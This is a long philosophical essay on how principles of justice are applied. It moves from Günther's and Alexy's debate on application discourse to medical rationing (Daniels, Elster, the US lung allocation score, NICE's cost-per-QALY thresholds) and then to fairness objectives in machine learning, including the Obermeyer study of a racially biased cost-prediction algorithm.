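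Günther calls the discussion in which X would do this an application discourse. The participants assume that the norms are valid and ask which of them fits the situation. They describe the situation as completely as they can and consider every norm that applies prima facie, meaning that it counts as a reason but may give way to others. Anyone who wants to set a norm aside has to say why. X might argue that promising was never meant to keep anyone from saving a life. In this simple case, Günther thinks the participants would arrive at a more specific norm: you should break a trivial promise when a friend needs help in an emergency.

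If X had promised to drive Smith to an operation and Jones only had a cold, X ought to keep his promise. Both norms remain valid in both cases. Günther rejects the idea of skipping general norms and asking what everyone could accept in each situation, because people would then have no valid norms to start from.

The distinction between justifying a principle and applying it helps explain the objection to the queue in the town square. The citizen who objects can agree that the state should raise the incomes of the poorest and treat them with respect. She is complaining that parliament described the policy as an extra £20 a week and left out the people who would be watching. If she is right, parliament has applied the difference principle badly, but the principle may still be sound.

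Günther's second stage is more open than the later stages of Rawls's four-stage sequence, which add facts while the principles' order of priority stays fixed. Günther thinks every way of life has its own priority rule for liberty and equality. He calls such an ordering of norms a paradigm. People rely on it in typical conflicts, but they can criticise it when new descriptions of situations change how the norms fit together. His ideal is a coherent system of all valid norms with exactly one right answer to each case, which is also what Dworkin's ideal judge looks for, but he says nobody will ever reach it. Two well-informed groups with different paradigms could therefore accept the same norms and still apply them differently.

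### Does application create new norms?

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy accepts that "is this norm valid?" and "does it fit this case?" are different questions, but denies that they need different kinds of discussion. Moral Soriano explains his objection with a case from Erich Maria Remarque's novel *Arch of Triumph*. Dr Ravic, a refugee from the Nazis who practises medicine illegally in Paris, comes across a woman badly injured by a falling beam. He can save her life, but if he helps, the police may find out that he has no papers and expel him, and the Gestapo may then arrest him. The norms "help the seriously injured" and "protect your own safety" are both valid, but he can't follow both.

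In the novel, Ravic helps at once. A defence in Günther's way would describe the situation as one in which he should help an injured woman even at the risk of his own safety. Alexy answers that this is a new norm, not a description, and that it needs its own justification because it does not follow from either of the original norms. Moral Soriano adds that even a description would need a justification, because Ravic could also have described the situation as one in which he should protect himself. Günther says the right description is the one under which the chosen norm coheres with all the other norms that apply. Moral Soriano considers this test empty, because either description could pass it. She thinks that if Günther gave it enough content to rule one out, it would become a test of justification. Eriksen, in *Democratic or jurist made law?*, quotes a similar complaint from Alexy, that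 the theory "does not say which aspects are to be considered in what way".

A formal scheme in Alexy's *Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) shows where the new norms come from. Let T be the general term in a rule, R what the rule requires, S a description of the case and a the particular thing or person in question. M is an intermediate description that connects S to T, and O means "it ought to be that". With a single intermediate step, the reasoning is:

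(1) for every x, if Tx, then ORx

(2) for every x, if Mx, then Tx

(3) for every x, if Sx, then Mx

(4) Sa

(5) therefore ORa.

Suppose a park bans vehicles, and its keeper wants to turn away an electric toy car. He argues that any machine that carries a person under its own power is a vehicle, and that electric toy cars are such machines. It follows that the toy car must stay out, but his definition also keeps out electric wheelchairs. If he won't accept that, he has to rewrite the definition. Whatever he writes will be a general norm that nobody adopted when the town banned vehicles, and it will cover many cases besides the toy car.

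This part of Alexy's objection seems right, and Günther's own example supports it, since his participants end up with a new norm about trivial promises. But application may still be a distinct stage. X and Jones can argue about when to break a trivial promise without asking again whether promises are binding at all. They treat some norms as settled while they work out another, which is a useful way to divide an argument even if both parts involve justification.

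In law, the division also affects who may decide. Alexy thinks that legal reasoning is a special case of general moral and practical reasoning, so judges may use moral arguments when the law does not settle a case. Habermas answers, in a passage that Eriksen quotes, that this blurs the "red line" between courts and legislatures. He would confine judges to the reasons that legislators gave for a statute or could have given. Eriksen grants that Alexy may be right that application discourses cannot guarantee correct decisions, but he prefers the separation on democratic grounds, because without it judges would choose the decisive reasons themselves. Yet judges would still make norms in hard cases under Habermas's limit, which restricts only the reasons they can use. A judge deciding about the toy car may find that the legislators could have given good reasons for either answer.

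### Fritsch's objection

Alexy also criticizes Günther's account of who takes part in the first stage, and Moral Soriano agrees. Although Günther limits the participants' time and knowledge, he still wants everyone affected by a norm to have a say in whether it is valid. But nobody knows exactly whom a norm will affect until cases arise. When a town bans vehicles from its park, people who will need an electric wheelchair in ten years don't know that they have a special interest in the ban.

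The philosopher Matthias Fritsch thinks the two stages are more closely connected than this. In *Equality and Singularity in Justification and Application Discourses* (2010), he argues that being applicable is part of what it is to be a norm. Norms do not mechanically produce the cases they apply to, so they cannot determine in advance whether they suit those cases. Yet the cases are the only reason for having norms. Fritsch concludes that a norm's justification is always incomplete for a conceptual reason, so even people who knew far more than we do could not complete it.

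Suppose that half the people who agree to "keep your promises" think it covers every casual "see you on Friday", and the other half think it covers only signed agreements. They agree on the wording but hardly on a norm. Günther can reply that they only need to share some typical cases, just as people who disagree about whether a toy car is a vehicle all recognise that a bus is one. This seems a good answer as long as the disputed cases don't affect the typical ones.

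Applying a principle is sometimes not a separate stage from justifying it. Fritsch (2006), in *Equal consideration of all*, gives the example of equal rights for all persons. For a long time, the accepted idea of a person excluded women, the poor, non-Christians and non-Europeans. Legislators who left out women had framed the norm itself with a narrow idea of who counted, rather than misapplying a sound norm to an unusual case. Fritsch argues that such selective interpretation affects the adoption of norms as much as their application. Habermas regards these exclusions as failures that societies can correct over time, because excluded people can demand to be heard in an open democratic debate. Fritsch agrees that such debate is indispensable, but he thinks the participants will always bring unexamined assumptions to it, as their ancestors did.

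Rawls's theory has a similar difficulty with people whose disabilities prevent them from ever cooperating in the normal way. Legislators who ask whether such people belong to the least advantaged seem to be applying the difference principle, but their answer changes whom the principle covers. The two stages therefore cannot be completely separate. Günther's own theory allows for this, since he says that if people cannot resolve a conflict by discussing application, they may have to ask whether one of the norms was valid in the first place.

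### Narrowing norms or doing without them

The American philosopher Henry Richardson openly accepts that people make new norms as they deal with cases. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he argues that people can rarely deduce an answer when norms conflict, and that if they weigh the norms by intuition, they hide their reasons. He proposes that they instead specify a norm by adding details of what to do, when, how, by whom and to whom. The narrower norm must still be a version of the original, so that anyone who satisfies it also satisfies the original. For example, someone could narrow "help your friends when they are ill" by adding "at once if they are in danger and otherwise after you have kept your promises to other people".

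A legislature could treat the difference principle in the same way. It might narrow "improve the prospects of the least advantaged" by adding "without making them display their poverty in public". Any policy that satisfies the narrower principle also satisfies the broader one. The legislature could defend the addition by pointing out that Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods.

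Richardson's test is whether the norms support one another better after the change, and whether people still accept the whole set on reflection. It resembles Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. This gives Richardson's coherence more content than Moral Soriano found in Günther's. A specification that let X go to a party while Jones died would conflict with convictions that almost everyone holds. But people have different convictions about the queue. Some could coherently specify the difference principle to forbid it, and others to allow any queue that raises incomes enough. Under Richardson's method the two sides would have to write down exactly where they differ, which is valuable, but they might not reach the same conclusion.

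The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that people do not need principles to reason morally. He calls this view particularism, and in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he bases it on the claim that a consideration can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. The fact that you lent me a book is normally a reason to return it to you. If I discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Similarly, a promise may give me no reason to act if someone extracted it by threats. Günther does not go this far, because he thinks a valid norm that applies to a situation always counts for something there, even when it has to give way. On Dancy's view, X should look at what matters in his situation, and he may do so correctly without having any general norm in mind.

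In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that a principle can mention the conditions under which a reason counts. "Keep your promises unless someone threatened you into making them" is still a principle. Dancy can answer that nobody could complete the list of conditions, which is also why Günther thought people could not produce a perfect norm. But people who know only some of the conditions still have a useful principle.

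Particularism is least helpful for institutions, which are Rawls's subject. If a tax office published no rates and judged each household individually, families could not plan their spending or tell whether the office had treated their neighbours better, even if it judged every case wisely. A society would therefore have good reason to adopt tax rules even if Dancy were right about moral thought. He could accept this, since he denies only that moral judgement depends on principles.

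### Principles that do not rest on facts

If people need to know the facts before they can apply a principle, it might seem that they should also wait for the facts before deciding which principles are right. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued the opposite in *Facts and Principles* (2003), and again in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). One of his examples also involves promises, and it goes roughly like this:

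1. Someone believes that people should keep their promises, because only then can others successfully pursue their projects.
2. This fact supports the principle only because of a more basic principle, such as that we should help people to pursue their projects.
3. The more basic principle does not depend on that fact. It could be true even if people were able to pursue their projects without relying on promises.
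4. It may depend on some other fact, for example that pursuing projects makes people happy. But then there must be a still more basic principle that explains why that fact matters.
5. The chain cannot go on for ever, so it ends in a principle that does not rest on any fact.

Cohen directs the argument at Rawls, whose parties choose their principles using general facts about economics and psychology. If Cohen is right, those principles cannot be fundamental. He calls them rules of regulation, which a society adopts to serve justice and its other aims. David Miller objects that a principle can presuppose facts without those facts being reasons for it. For instance, a principle about promises makes sense only for creatures that plan ahead. Cohen can include the presupposition in the principle by saying that if there are creatures that plan ahead, they should treat one another's plans in a certain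 way. His conclusion then remains true but is less surprising.

Cohen's conclusion is compatible with everything Kant and Günther say about application, because it concerns why a principle is right rather than how people can use it. "Help people to pursue their projects" might be true whatever the facts are, but X still has to find out that Jones is ill and decide whether sitting with him for an evening would help. Cohen's regress goes from a principle to the reasons for it and ends in another principle, while Kant's goes from a principle to a case and ends in a judgement. If anything, Cohen's view leaves more to do later, because his fundamental principles are more abstract than Rawls's and so further from any particular law.

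### Keeping judgement in check

Kant's argument shows that somebody must use judgement, but not that they will use it well or that other people can predict the result. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which fifty American federal judges read files on the same offenders and proposed sentences. In an extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years and a fine of $65,000. Since the files were identical, the difference came from the judges. Detailed guidelines later reduced such differences, though many judges complained that the guidelines kept them from taking proper account of individual circumstances.

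One control is to make officials give their reasons in public. A park keeper who turns away a wheelchair user out of personal dislike would have to invent another reason, and others could ask whether he had followed it before. Eriksen thinks citizens have a right to a justification for the norms that affect them, and he wants public debate to test these norms before judges apply them. But he admits this is an imperfect standard of justice, and a judge can still write a respectable opinion for a decision she reached out of prejudice.

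Precedent makes judgement more predictable. Günther observes that legal systems rank norms in advance for typical conflicts, because people need to know what courts will do and time for argument is limited. He thinks this is why law has an established doctrine and ethics does not. A judge who follows earlier decisions has fewer chances to favour someone, but she may also repeat an old injustice. Alexy allows for both points in *The Special Case Thesis and the Dual Nature of Law*, arguing that statutes, precedents and doctrine are necessary for legal certainty but not enough to make a decision correct.

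Officials can also check a decision by asking whether they would accept the same reasoning in other cases. In Alexy's scheme, lines 2 and 3 hold for every x, so the park keeper may not use one definition of a vehicle for a toy car and another for a wheelchair unless he can point to a relevant difference between them. This check would detect a keeper who admitted his friends' children and turned away everyone else's, but not one who excluded every wheelchair on the ground that it is a vehicle, because his reasoning would be consistent. Someone would have to challenge his definition, most likely the people he has kept out of the park.

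## What has to be decided when principles are applied to medical care?

Health services are a good test of these theories because they cannot postpone hard cases. A hospital with one liver has to choose who gets it this week. Walzer and Dworkin disagreed about what medicine means to Americans, and Rawls at first left illness out of his theory. The American philosopher Norman Daniels tried to extend Rawls's theory to cover illness, but found that the extension did not answer the hardest rationing questions.

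### Health and opportunity

Daniels defines health as the normal functioning of a member of our species, and disease and disability as departures from it. He thinks illness matters to justice because it narrows people's opportunities. Every society has a "normal opportunity range", the set of life plans that reasonable people there might pursue, and a person's talents would ordinarily let her pursue some of them. A stroke at forty rules out many of those plans. Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, a society must use its schools to offset disadvantages of birth. Daniels argues that the principle also covers hospitals, clean water and safe workplaces, which keep people able to use their talents.

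This approach leaves health off the list of primary goods, so legislators don't have to set a rate of exchange between health and income in the index. But Rawls wrote the principle for access to jobs and offices, and Daniels extends it to life plans in general. Cost is also a problem, because a legislature that took Rawls's order of priority literally would pay for every treatment that restored some opportunity before it raised the incomes of the poorest. Daniels does not want health care to absorb the whole budget, so he needs a way to limit spending on it.

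The theory does better at identifying the good, since it explains why a hip replacement meets a need and a facelift usually does not. But people have to know about the society before they can apply the theory. Daniels's example is dyslexia, which closes off far more life plans in a society where everyone reads than in one where few people do. Daniels also points out in *Equity of Access to Health Care* that health services have many functions, some more urgent than others, so it is hard even to say what equal access to them would be.

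Bioethicists often test Daniels's definition of disease with two boys who will both grow to only 160 centimetres without hormone treatment. One has a brain tumour that damaged his supply of growth hormone, and the other has short parents. They face the same disadvantages, but only the first has a disease, so Daniels would normally offer treatment only to that boy. Daniels defends this as a workable limit on what society owes people. But the limit comes from his definition of disease, since a concern for opportunity would give both boys the same claim.

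### Four unsolved problems

In *Four Unsolved Rationing Problems* (1994), Daniels conceded that general principles, including his own, lack the detail needed to choose among patients who all have a legitimate claim.

One problem is whether to give people fair chances or seek the best outcome. Suppose two patients will die within weeks without a liver. A transplant would give Patient A twenty more years and Patient B ten. A hospital that seeks the best outcome will choose A, and B will have no chance at all. If it tosses a coin, the expected gain falls from twenty years to fifteen. A lottery weighted by benefit, with a two-thirds chance for A and a one-third chance for B, would give an expected gain of about 16.7 years. Both patients stand to lose every opportunity they have left, so fair equality of opportunity gives each a strong claim. But that principle does not determine how many expected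 years the hospital should give up for a fairer chance.

Another decision is how much priority to give the sickest patients when they would benefit less than others. Most people think the sickest should have some, but not absolute, priority, and the principle of giving them priority does not specify how much.

The aggregation problem is the question of when small benefits to many people should outweigh a large benefit to a few. Oregon faced it in 1990, when a state commission ranked about 1,600 treatments for its Medicaid programme by cost and benefit. The physician David Hadorn reported the figures in 1991. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and added 0.08 of full health for four years, or 0.32 healthy years. Removing an inflamed appendix cost $5,744 and added 0.97 of full health for 48 years, or about 46.6 healthy years. For the price of one appendix operation, the state could cap 150 teeth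 and gain 48 healthy years, so tooth capping ranked slightly higher. The arithmetic was correct, but hardly anyone would let a patient die of appendicitis to cap 150 teeth. The commission abandoned the list, grouped treatments into broad categories and adjusted some rankings by hand.

Daniels's last problem is deciding when people should accept an allocation because a fair democratic process produced it. Oregon held public meetings and asked residents by telephone to rate how bad various conditions would be. In 1992 the federal government rejected the revised plan, partly because it thought those ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people. On that view, asking the public was not enough to make the ranking fair.

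### Accountability for reasonableness

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided whether to cover new treatments. They came to think that people who disagree about rationing principles might still agree on a fair way to make the decisions. They called their proposal accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

1. Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
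2. Relevance: they rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited money.
3. Revision and appeals: patients and doctors can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that they meet the other three conditions.

The process resembles Rawls's pure procedural justice, because Daniels does not think people have a prior standard detailed enough to identify the right result. Two health authorities could both meet the conditions and reach opposite decisions about the same drug, and Daniels accepts that both might be fair. A patient whose authority refused the drug may find this hard to accept, but she would at least know why it refused and how to appeal.

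In 2009 the bioethicist Annette Rid questioned whether the process makes decisions fair as well as legitimate. A committee could publish its reasons, hear appeals and still give less weight to saving disabled people's lives. Daniels can answer that fair-minded people would not accept its reasons as relevant, but this answer relies on a judgement about justice that the committee's procedure did not produce. The more the relevance condition excludes, the more it works as a standard for results, but if it excludes very little, a committee can follow every step and still treat people badly. Daniels can accept a few outside limits, such as a ban on discrimination, and leave the rest to the process. That seems right to me, but it means the process only partly replaces principles.

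### What institutions do

In *Local Justice*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions choose patients for transplants, students for college, workers to lay off and men to draft. *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources* (2009) defines local justice as the allocation of scarce goods and necessary burdens by institutions. Its aim is to explain such choices rather than judge them.

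Elster tried to list every principle that institutions use. *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007) sorts his list into groups. Some principles are egalitarian (equal shares, lotteries, taking turns). Others depend on time (queues, waiting lists, seniority) or status (age, residence, family). The rest depend on a person's situation, including need, past contribution and how much good the resource would do. Institutions nearly always mix these principles, often in a points system.

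Even a single principle, such as efficiency, can select different patients depending on which good it is meant to promote, so someone has to decide that first. Elster notes that transplant doctors who speak of using a kidney efficiently usually mean giving it to the patient least likely to reject it. Avoiding the most years of dialysis would favour young patients, and keeping down the cost of treatment would favour those who can return to paid work.

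Criteria differ between goods partly because different people control them. In Elster's account, politicians care about total costs, the officials who hand out the good follow the norms of their profession, and the people who want it press for rules that suit them. Doctors tend to favour the critically ill patient in front of them even when someone else would gain more, while colleges look for ability. Criteria also vary between countries because their laws and organised groups differ. American unions have won layoff rules that protect the longest-serving workers, while German law also makes employers consider age and dependants.

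An institution's motives can be worse than its rules suggest. Pies and Viebranz retell Elster's example of Harvard, which caused a scandal in 1923 with a quota on Jewish students. Yale got a similar result by seeking geographical diversity, which reduced the number of students from New York. Partly for this reason, institutions favor criteria that are easy to check, such as seniority, which leave officials little room for prejudice or bribes but may match need poorly. Elster (2012), in *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons*, observes that institutions comparing people's welfare also tend to use proxies for it.

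People also change their behaviour in response to rules. In *Local Justice*, a review of Elster's book, Roth (1993) describes doctors who put unborn babies on the heart transplant list to build up the babies' waiting time. The transplant network had to change the rule. Waiting time had been a reasonable sign of need because most patients get sicker as they wait, but many of these babies would not begin to deteriorate until birth. Roth adds that Elster's wide range of cases produced no concise set of organising principles.

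Elster's findings suggest that officials seldom take an allocation rule directly from a theory of justice. The findings cannot show which criteria are just, since an institution may choose badly.

### The American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States. Since March 2023 it has ranked lung patients by a single score. When lungs become available, each eligible patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on eight attributes. The score multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

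score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, gives the current weights, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the earlier ones.

| Attribute | Earlier weight | Present weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
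| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

According to Valapour and colleagues, the network chose the original weights using several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which estimates from people's choices how much importance they give each factor. The lung committee also consulted the public in 2021 before the board met to vote. Valapour and colleagues say the network can adjust the weights to reflect "a contemporary and collective ethos of the lung transplant community". That ethos may be mistaken, but the weights make it explicit enough for people to criticise.

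The ratings contain value judgements as well. If a patient would live an average of d days over the next year without a transplant, her urgency rating is

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

This curve rises steeply for patients close to death. Someone expected to live 300 days gets a rating of 3 per cent, and someone expected to live 100 days gets 39 per cent. The rating for survival after a transplant follows a straight line, because it is the number of expected days divided by 1,826.

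Suppose lungs become available from a donor with blood type O, so patients of any blood type can use them. Ruth would live 150 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,200 days of the next five years with one. She has blood type O, and her hospital is 700 nautical miles away. Omar would live 300 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one. He has type A, and his hospital is 30 miles away. Both are adults, and neither has donated an organ or has antibodies against donors. They have the same height and diagnosis, so height adds equally to both scores and can be left out.

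| Points for | Ruth, earlier | Omar, earlier | Ruth, present | Omar, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.9 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.4 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 7.9 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 35.2 | 31.6 | 34.1 | 35.3 |

Ruth would have got the first offer under the earlier rules, but Omar gets it now, though nothing about either patient has changed. In an emergency vote on 20 November 2025, the network's board raised the weight for distance and replaced the formula behind it. The organisations that offer organs to hospitals had increasingly been skipping patients on the list, and the board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top would make the order easier to follow.

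This is a serious reason, since a fair ranking does little good if people ignore it. But the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* objects that the board acted without consulting the public and against the unanimous opposition of the lung committee. By Daniels and Sabin's conditions, the board did well to publish its reasons, and the emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it following public comment, though patients who lose their place in the meantime cannot recover the lost time.

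The shape of the urgency curve matters as much as the weights. If the network scored urgency on a straight line, Ruth would still come first under the current weights, by 42.4 to 38.7.

The network had already changed the curve for blood type too. Type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, who are about half the total, but patients of every type can compete for those lungs. On the score's antibody curve, a patient who cannot use half of all donors gets only 9 per cent of the available points. The steeper scale for blood type gives type O patients all the available points. OPTN (2023) proposed a correction within months of the score's launch, and HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, dates the change to 27 September 2023. The lung committee later planned to do more for type O patients, but the board told it to deal with the skipped patients first. The new weight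 for distance has cut Ruth's blood type advantage over Omar from 4.7 points to 4.4.

### The price of a healthy year in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the health service in England should pay for. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. As NICE explains, patients answer a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Researchers convert the answers into a number using a survey in which members of the public judged how bad different states of health would be. NICE then divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings.

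In April 2026, NICE's standard cost-effectiveness range rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE says it is right for elected ministers to decide how much a tax-funded service spends. It announced that the change was meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) linked the rise to the US trade deal. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year.

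These aims have little to do with what the threshold is supposed to measure. The health service has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other care. NICE's 2026 manual says the right maximum price depends on the health those other patients lose, but that NICE lacks the information to work it out precisely. It therefore uses a range, and no price leads to automatic approval or refusal. Above £25,000, committees consider how certain the evidence is, benefits the QALY misses, and effects on health inequality. Above £35,000, they need an increasingly strong case.

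Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more than current care and adds 0.8 QALYs, which comes to £37,500 per QALY. If £25,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, other patients lose 1.2 QALYs to pay for it, a net loss of 0.4. But NICE may multiply the benefit by 1.2 or 1.7 when the disease is severe. The drug then costs £31,250 per weighted QALY with the lower multiplier, which is within the range, or about £22,100 with the higher one, which is below it. According to the manual, such a drug can reduce total health and still deserve approval, because there is a moral reason to value its benefits more. The multipliers are an answer to Daniels's question about how much priority the sickest should have.

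NICE measures severity by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) patients lose under current care, both in total and as a proportion of what they could otherwise expect. It uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. Suppose older patients could expect 10 QALYs without their disease and get 0.4 with it. They lose 9.6 QALYs, or 96 per cent, and get a multiplier of 1.7. Younger patients who could expect 24 and get 8 lose 16 QALYs, but get a multiplier of only 1.2. A rule that used total loss alone would favour the younger group. A report on NICE's public dialogue recommended research into whether these multipliers match public values. NICE found that many participants in the dialogue took a more nuanced view of extra weight for severe disease once they learned that other patients would lose care.

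Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate threshold of £100,000 per QALY. If a patient would gain more than 10 QALYs, NICE can weight the benefit by up to three, which raises the threshold to as much as £300,000 per QALY. *NICE's new methods* argues that special treatment of this kind has become normal. Yet figures from ABPI, the drug companies' trade body, show that committees were strict in ordinary cases. Under the old range, most decisions used a threshold at the lower end or below £20,000.

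### Before and after the formula

People decided which good each formula would count before anyone calculated a score. The lung score counts survival only up to five years after a transplant, so a man of twenty-five who might live forty more years gets no more credit than an older patient who would live five. The score it replaced stopped after one year. NICE counts whole lifetimes. In 2026 it adopted a more detailed questionnaire, and Lamb (2026), writing on behalf of the drug industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve lives without extending them.

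They also chose the weights, for reasons ranging from the views of the transplant community to a government's economic policy. The formulas apply the same weights to every patient or drug, which is a real improvement over fifty judges giving the same offender different sentences. But the board could not have used consistency to decide whether distance should count for 10 points or 15.

The formulas help most with application, though some help more than others. Once the network has set the weights for the lung score and doctors have supplied the medical facts, nobody has to decide whether Ruth or Omar comes first. NICE's calculation only narrows the decision, which a committee then has to make and explain. Lung allocation still involves some judgement, because a hospital can decline an offer on a patient's behalf, and doctors can ask a review board for extra points when the score does not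 reflect a patient's condition.

People can also reconsider the weights after seeing the results, as they did with blood type. The network needed no new theory of justice to see that type O patients deserved more points, because it already wanted to offset biological disadvantages and could check whether the score did so. It is much harder to check whether Ruth should lose her place because of 670 extra miles of travel.

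## What must be settled before a principle of justice can be a training objective?

The American transplant network's board chose the eight weights in its lung score. Engineers who build a learning system usually let a computer find the weights. They give it past examples and a training objective, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. The computer then adjusts the weights repeatedly to get the best score it can. For a system that predicts medical bills, the objective might be the average gap between predicted and actual bills, which the computer makes as small as possible. Engineers call the outcome the system learns to predict, here the bill, the label. Nobody has to decide how much a diabetes diagnosis should add to the prediction, because the computer works that out from the examples.

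Someone still has to choose the objective and specify it more fully than a legislature specifies a law. A legislature can write "the least advantaged" into a law and leave officials to work out who they are, but a computer can't maximise an objective until every term in it stands for a number the computer can calculate.

### The difference principle as a formula

Suppose engineers want a system to follow the difference principle. They could have it choose the policy under which the group with the lowest average benefit does best:

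choose π from Π to maximise the smallest M(g, π) among all g in G.

Here Π is the set of available policies, G is the set of groups, and M(g, π) is the average benefit to members of group g under policy π. Computer scientists call this pattern maximin because it maximises a minimum.

The formula takes the groups, the measure of benefit and the available policies as given. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) similarly separate a distributive pattern from what people share and who shares it. They mention a version of maximin, published in 2020, that maximises accuracy for the group whose predictions are least accurate. They note that its inventors gave no moral reason for caring about accuracy. If the measure combines several goods, someone must also decide how to weigh them, and Fleurbaey's theorems showed that this is a moral choice.

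An example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a health service has two groups of patients of equal size, A and B. Policy P spends 8 units of money per person on group A and 5 on group B, while policy Q spends 6 on each. If the measure is spending, the worst-off group gets 5 under P and 6 under Q, so a rule that favors the worst-off group selects Q.

But a unit of money buys 5 healthy days in group A and 10 in group B. Under P, group A gets 40 healthy days per person and group B gets 50. Under Q, they get 30 and 60. If the measure is healthy days, group A is worst off under both and gets more under P, so P satisfies the rule.

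Now suppose that half of each group lives in the city and half in the country, and that the healthy days fall like this:

| Patients | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|
| A, urban | 20 | 30 |
| A, rural | 60 | 30 |
| B, urban | 40 | 60 |
| B, rural | 60 | 60 |

The averages for A and B are the same as before. But if the service groups its patients by region, urban patients average 30 days under P and rural patients 60, while both average 45 under Q. The lowest average is now higher under Q, so the rule picks Q again, although the measure is still healthy days and nobody's treatment has changed.

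Treating the four rows as four groups also favours Q, by 30 to 20. When the service compared only A with B, it chose the policy that leaves urban patients in group A with 20 days, the worst result in the table, because A's rural patients raised the group's average. Hertweck and colleagues object to group averages for this reason. They would instead maximise the expected benefit of the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals. This is closer to the idea of helping those at the bottom, and it avoids having to choose between regions and other groupings to find them. But the 5 per cent cutoff is also a choice, much like Rawls's suggestion of half the median income. Rawls compares groups, but he identifies the lowest one mainly by its members' low income and wealth, so he would have no reason to start with A and B.

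The choice also depends on which policies are listed. A third policy could cost the same as P but spend 8.5 units on group A and 4.5 on group B. The groups would get 42.5 and 45 healthy days, so it would beat P when the service compares A with B, but the computer can choose it only if someone has included it. Hertweck and colleagues point out that anyone can check whether people have equal shares by looking at the shares. To check whether the worst off have as much as possible, one must know what else could have happened. An engineer might be able to change only who gets a place in a programme, whereas a legislature could ask why a unit buys half as many healthy days in group A and perhaps build a clinic there.

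### The algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places on these programmes are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and the patients' diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

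The algorithm did not use race, but among patients at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to identify patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending in the following year. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An accurate prediction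 of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on different labels. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
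| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predicted reasonably well by the usual standards, but the proportion of Black patients in the top group almost doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions. The study also estimates that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This larger increase comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The increase measures the size of the disparity and did not result from changing the label.

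The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

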